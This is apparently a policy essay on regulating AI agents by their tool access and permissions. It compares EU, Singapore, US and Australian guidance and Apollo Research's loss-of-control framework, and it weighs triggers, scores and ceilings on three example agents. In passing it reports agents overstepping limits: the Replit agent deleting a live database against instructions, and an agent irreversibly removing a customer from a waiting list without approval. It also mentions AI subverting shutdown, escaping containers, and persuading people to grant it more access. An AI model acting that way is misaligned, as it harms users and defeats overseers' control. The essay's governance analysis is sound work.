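The Act also assesses models here, but an agent's tools depend on how somebody has set it up. One model may run in a chatbot with no tools and in a coding agent with a command line. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) partly deals with this by treating versions with different tools as different versions of a model. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes "access to tools",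 computing power and physical systems. The list also includes the level of human oversight and the number of users, so it can account for approval gates and for a popular chatbot with an empty inventory.

The code also attaches duties to changes in access. According to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code must report to the EU's AI Office on each model and why its risks are acceptable. They must update the report if something, such as "access to additional tools", materially undermines that justification. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change. This comes close to a legal trigger based on access, but the developer judges whether the change is material. Signatories must also define their risk tiers in terms of the model's capabilities.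 They may add other suitable measures, which could include access, but can't rely on access alone.

The chapter's chairs assumed while drafting it that only 5 to 15 developers would have these obligations, so it wouldn't apply to the online shop that gives its refund agent a payment key.

The code already requires a strict access inventory for one asset, the parameters of an unreleased model. Signatories have to keep a registry of every device and location that stores the parameters, authorize only the software and people that need access, and recheck this access at least every six months. This is practical because one company owns the parameters and controls access to them, whereas an agent's access is usually spread over services that belong to several companies.

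The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), comes closer to describing an inventory of an agent. It was first published in January, and MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that a revised version followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The January version sorts risk factors by whether they affect the severity of harm or its likelihood. Severity depends partly on whether sensitive data is involved, whether the agent can write as well as read, whether it has a few set tools or an unlimited browser, and whether people can reverse its actions. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. Access to outside systems appears under both headings, because a connection that lets an agent leak data also exposes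 it to planted instructions.

IMDA advises companies to give agents "only the minimum tools and data access" and to require approval before irreversible actions such as payments. It also suggests that a user shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than the user has. This limit is unusually easy to enforce because an auditor could check it by comparing the user's permissions with the agent's. But it does little to restrict a coding agent whose user can already delete the company's database.

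The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released joint guidance on May 1 with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends "never granting" agentic AI "broad or unrestricted access". The web version adds that this applies especially to sensitive data and critical systems. Cybersecurity Dive also quotes advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. These are strictly worded recommendations, and a court would need a definition of "broad" before it could enforce them. TechInformed reports that the guidance has five areas of risk, including privilege and behavior as separate areas.

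NIST is working on how services recognize agents. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, aims to produce voluntary guidelines and includes research on agent authentication and identity. NIST also took comments until April 2 on a concept paper about identity and authorization. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security* that respondents to an earlier request widely agreed basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Part of the reason, according to IMDA, is that authorization systems typically have fixed scopes and assume a single user, so they cope badly with an agent that acts for several people or starts other agents.

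American legislation has focused more on conduct. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines loss of control by what a system does, such as altering safety constraints without authorization or subverting shutdown mechanisms. An inventory could help show that a system had done one of these things, but access alone would not meet the definition.

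*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveys eleven legal and policy frameworks and finds no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Osmond and Jego argue that existing definitions cover both too much and too little because they focus on how advanced a model is and neglect permissions, sandboxes and the code around the model. In their example, a large new model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older one that can write to a database in a loop has a lot. Their argument supports basing rules on access. But they go too far when they write that an agent's instructions and tools strictly bound its purpose. Tools do set a bound, but instructions can fail, as when the Replit agent deleted a live database despite being told repeatedly to change nothing.

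### Apollo's framework

The most developed proposal to govern AI systems by their access is *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the safety organization Apollo Research. They would prefer to regulate the capabilities and tendencies that could lead to a loss of control, but think nobody knows enough to do this yet. Researchers disagree about which capabilities are necessary for a loss of control, which smaller abilities make them up, and how much of each would be dangerous. Companies also set thresholds for each capability separately, which may miss dangerous combinations.

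Stix and colleagues therefore propose acting on three things that people can control from outside the model:

- deployment context, the task an AI system has and the setting where it works;
- affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world;
- permissions, what people have authorized it to do with those resources.

For example, they say a military system that scans old documents poses a different risk from one that helps select targets. They regard AI research, critical infrastructure and many military uses as high-stakes. In any setting, they would have officials ask whether the system needs each affordance, consider every action that affordance makes possible, and then reduce permissions to the minimum for the task. They would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

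Their main practical argument is that permissions "can be easily assessed and actioned". They are right that permissions are easy to act on. An official who finds a model's tendencies worrying may have no way to change them, but can order a company to cancel a key. Permissions are easy to assess when they are set out in a policy that a solver can read, but not when they come from a forgotten token in a container. The distinction they draw between affordances and permissions also needs care. They describe a system that can technically use a social media site but lacks permission to publish. The missing permission limits the system only if the site would refuse the post.

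The framework is meant for disasters on a national scale or worse. Stix and colleagues classify the Replit deletion as less serious than loss of control. Their case for limiting access still applies to smaller harms, but their list of high-stakes settings isn't designed to identify the agents that cause such harms.

In the longer term, they expect companies and governments to come under growing pressure to relax limits on access, because the limits make systems less useful. A much more capable system might also persuade people to give it more access, or get around the limits in ways nobody foresaw. The first problem is probably more immediate for a regulator, because companies already want agents that do more.

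### A trigger, a score or a ceiling

A legislator can give an inventory legal effect as a trigger, a score or a ceiling. A trigger imposes duties, such as registration or testing, on anyone whose agent has a listed kind of access. A score adds up an agent's access, and duties grow with the total. A ceiling forbids certain access unless specified safeguards are in place. The choice affects how well companies can predict their obligations, what compliance costs, and how often the rule covers a safe agent (over-inclusion) or misses a dangerous one (under-inclusion).

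| Use | Legal certainty | Cost | Over-inclusion | Under-inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High for a named tool, lower for an effect | Low for agents clearly outside the rule | Covers well-confined agents that have a listed tool | Misses unlisted routes to the same effect |
| Score | Low, since people can dispute each weight and rating | High, since every agent needs a full inventory | Many harmless tools add up to a high total | One powerful tool may count for little |
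| Ceiling | High if a service enforces it, low if it uses words like "broad" | The safeguard, plus the loss of useful work | Restricts reliable agents too | Covers only the access that somebody thought to list |

A score depends on weights that nobody knows how to set, although it looks fairer than a trigger because it avoids treating two nearly identical agents differently. Suppose each narrow tool that can change something adds 1 point and each general-purpose tool adds 5. An agent with eight narrow tools scores 8. If its owner replaces them with a single command line, the score falls to 5, although the agent can now do more. Raising the command line to 100 points would fix this, but then any agent with a general-purpose tool would outrank nearly every agent without one, and the score would work much like a trigger.

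Scores are easier to defend when no one's legal position depends on them. A regulator with 20 inspectors and 5,000 agents to inspect could use a rough score to decide which to inspect first, and correct the weights as the inspectors learn more.

Using an inventory to trigger legal duties creates less work, since the owner of an agent with no listed access has little to do. But it also gives owners a reason to keep each agent's access just below the threshold. If duties start when an agent can spend $10,000 a day, a company might run ten agents that can each spend $9,999. The limit therefore has to apply to the total a company's agents can spend.

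A ceiling suits harms for which the worst case matters more than the average. The law can also place it on the service that grants access. If a bank must refuse unapproved agent payments above a certain amount, the limit holds even if the agent found a key that its owner forgot to list. But the bank has to know that an agent is making the request, which is why the work on agent identity matters. A mistaken ceiling is the hardest of the three to justify, because it stops a useful agent entirely, while an unnecessary trigger only makes its owner do some paperwork or testing.

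### Testing a trigger on three agents

Consider three agents, none of which needs a person's approval to act:

- A chatbot answers questions from the public and can search the web and read pages.
- A coding agent has a command line on a developer's laptop and runs under the developer's account.
- A payment agent pays a company's suppliers. It has one tool, and the payment company refuses anything above $500 a day.

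The coding agent has by far the most direct power. It can delete the developer's files and use any service the laptop is logged in to. The payment agent can lose at most $500 a day, and the chatbot can do little except send web requests. A trigger based on direct impact should therefore cover the coding agent and probably leave out the other two.

A rule could apply to any agent that has a general-purpose tool. This would cover the coding agent but not the payment agent. It would cover the chatbot only if web search counts as general-purpose, and raters tend to disagree about that. Legislators could settle the question by exempting tools that only search and read, and the rule would then classify all three agents correctly.

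A rule like this would probably cover most agents that do varied work, so it would do little to help a regulator decide which of them to worry about. About half of the tool downloads in Stein's data were general-purpose, and nearly all of those were for tools that could act. If an agent had three tools, each drawn independently from all the downloads, the chance that at least one was general-purpose would be 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. With five tools it would be about 97%. Companies don't choose tools at random, so the real share may be quite different. The rule would also treat an agent that runs code in an empty container with no network connection the same as one with access to the developer's whole laptop.

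A rule could instead name the tools that cause concern, such as those for making payments, deleting databases and sending email. Such a rule is clear, and a company can check in a few minutes whether it applies. But it covers only the payment agent, whose losses already have a firm limit. It misses the coding agent, which has none of these tools but may be able to do all three things through the command line. The rule would also encourage companies to replace named tools with a command line, which would make their agents harder to control.

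A better trigger for legal duties would name effects. Duties could apply if no enforced approval gate stops an agent from moving more than $10,000 a day, permanently deleting other people's data, or issuing new credentials by any route available to it. To make this workable, the law could presume that an agent with a general-purpose tool for acting can cause all the listed effects unless its owner proves otherwise. The AI Act's compute threshold is also a presumption, and the chairs of the code's safety chapter have asked for a quick and reliable way for developers to contest it.

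| Trigger | Chatbot with search | Coding agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any general-purpose tool | Depends on the definition | Covered | Not covered |
| Named tools | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Listed effects, with a presumption | Not covered | Covered unless the owner proves a limit | Not covered |

The owner of the coding agent could stop the third rule from applying by moving the agent into a container that holds one project's files and a key for that project alone. The owner could cite the container's rules and the key's scope as evidence. Unlike swapping one tool name for another, this change would make the agent safer, so the rule would give owners a good reason to make it.

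This trigger is less certain than a list of names because somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Small companies may find that evidence hard to produce and accept duties they don't need. The container also has to prevent the model inside it from escaping. The rule still leaves out the chatbot, which is correct for direct impact, but if the concern is persuasion, the law would need a separate trigger, perhaps the number of users.

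### Who should attest to what

No company knows enough to vouch for a whole inventory. The code of practice asks a model's developer to document how the model is built into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". Osmond and Jego describe a company that takes a freely downloadable model, wraps it in software that runs it in a loop, and connects it to a live database. The model's developer may never learn that this agent exists. Responsibility for an inventory should therefore mostly follow control over the agent's setup, with each company attesting to what it controls:

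- The service that issues a credential attests to what the credential allows and which limits the service enforces.
- The maker of a tool attests to what a stated version of its code does, including side effects.
- The maker of the application attests to which actions need approval by default and whether users can turn this off.
- The organization that runs the agent attests to which tools, credentials and gates are in use, how its own systems connect them, and who reviews requests.

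The organization that runs the agent will need contracts to get this information from the others. IMDA recommends that companies check whether suppliers offer narrowly scoped keys, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If a supplier doesn't offer these, IMDA suggests using another product or giving the agent less to do, for example by keeping sensitive data away from it.

The organization can swear to what it searched, when, and how, and that it canceled every credential it couldn't account for, even though nobody can honestly swear that an agent has no access beyond what the inventory lists. A court could then ask whether the search was reasonable, for example whether PocketOS had asked its hosting provider for a list of its tokens.

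The scheme works worst for individuals. A person who installs a coding agent on a home computer can't be expected to list everything their account can reach. It would make more sense to require the agent's maker to ship it in a container and attest to the default settings.

### How often to renew the list

Stix and colleagues recommend reassessing at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. The code of practice does both. It requires a new assessment before a deliberate material change, and it requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have stayed the same or another exception applies.

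A review every six months is far too infrequent to be the only check on an agent. A new tool, a new credential, a wider environment or the removal of an approval gate should require a new inventory entry before it takes effect. Automatic checks can run daily, but people need more time to search for forgotten credentials. Searching twice a year might be reasonable, though there is no evidence that this interval is better than three months or a year.

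Old versions of the inventory are also worth keeping, because investigators need to know what the agent could do on the day of an accident, and the owner may have canceled the relevant key within minutes. The code requires developers to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, which would be a sensible minimum here too.

### What the law would still have to test

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that agents may find shortcuts that achieve a goal in a way the user didn't intend. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes the incident behind the warning. To complete its user's task, an agent removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and couldn't undo it. If the agent had ordinary access to the list, an inventory would have shown that it could remove people, but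 only a test of its behavior could have shown that it was likely to do so. The directorate also mentions agents that exploit software vulnerabilities, which an inventory would miss too.

An inventory does help people design such tests. The code requires developers to test a model with tools that match its expected use, and the inventory lists those tools. A useful test of the waiting-list agent, for example, would have had to include a waiting list.

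An inventory can also help developers decide when to test. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of its full evaluations, so nobody could repeat one after every change to a tool. But it also provides for lighter evaluations at points that developers define in advance, and they can define those points by affordances. A company could run a short test whenever an agent gains a new credential, and a full one when the agent's calculated reach first includes an irreversible effect. The inventory would then only have to identify which changes warrant a test, not prove that the agent is dangerous.

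The people who approve an agent's requests need testing too. IMDA recommends that companies regularly audit how well human oversight works. A law that exempts agents with an approval gate should require the results of such an audit.

Tool access is the wrong place to start when assessing persuasion, because the code requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation even for a model that can only talk. The other three risks that every signatory must assess are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
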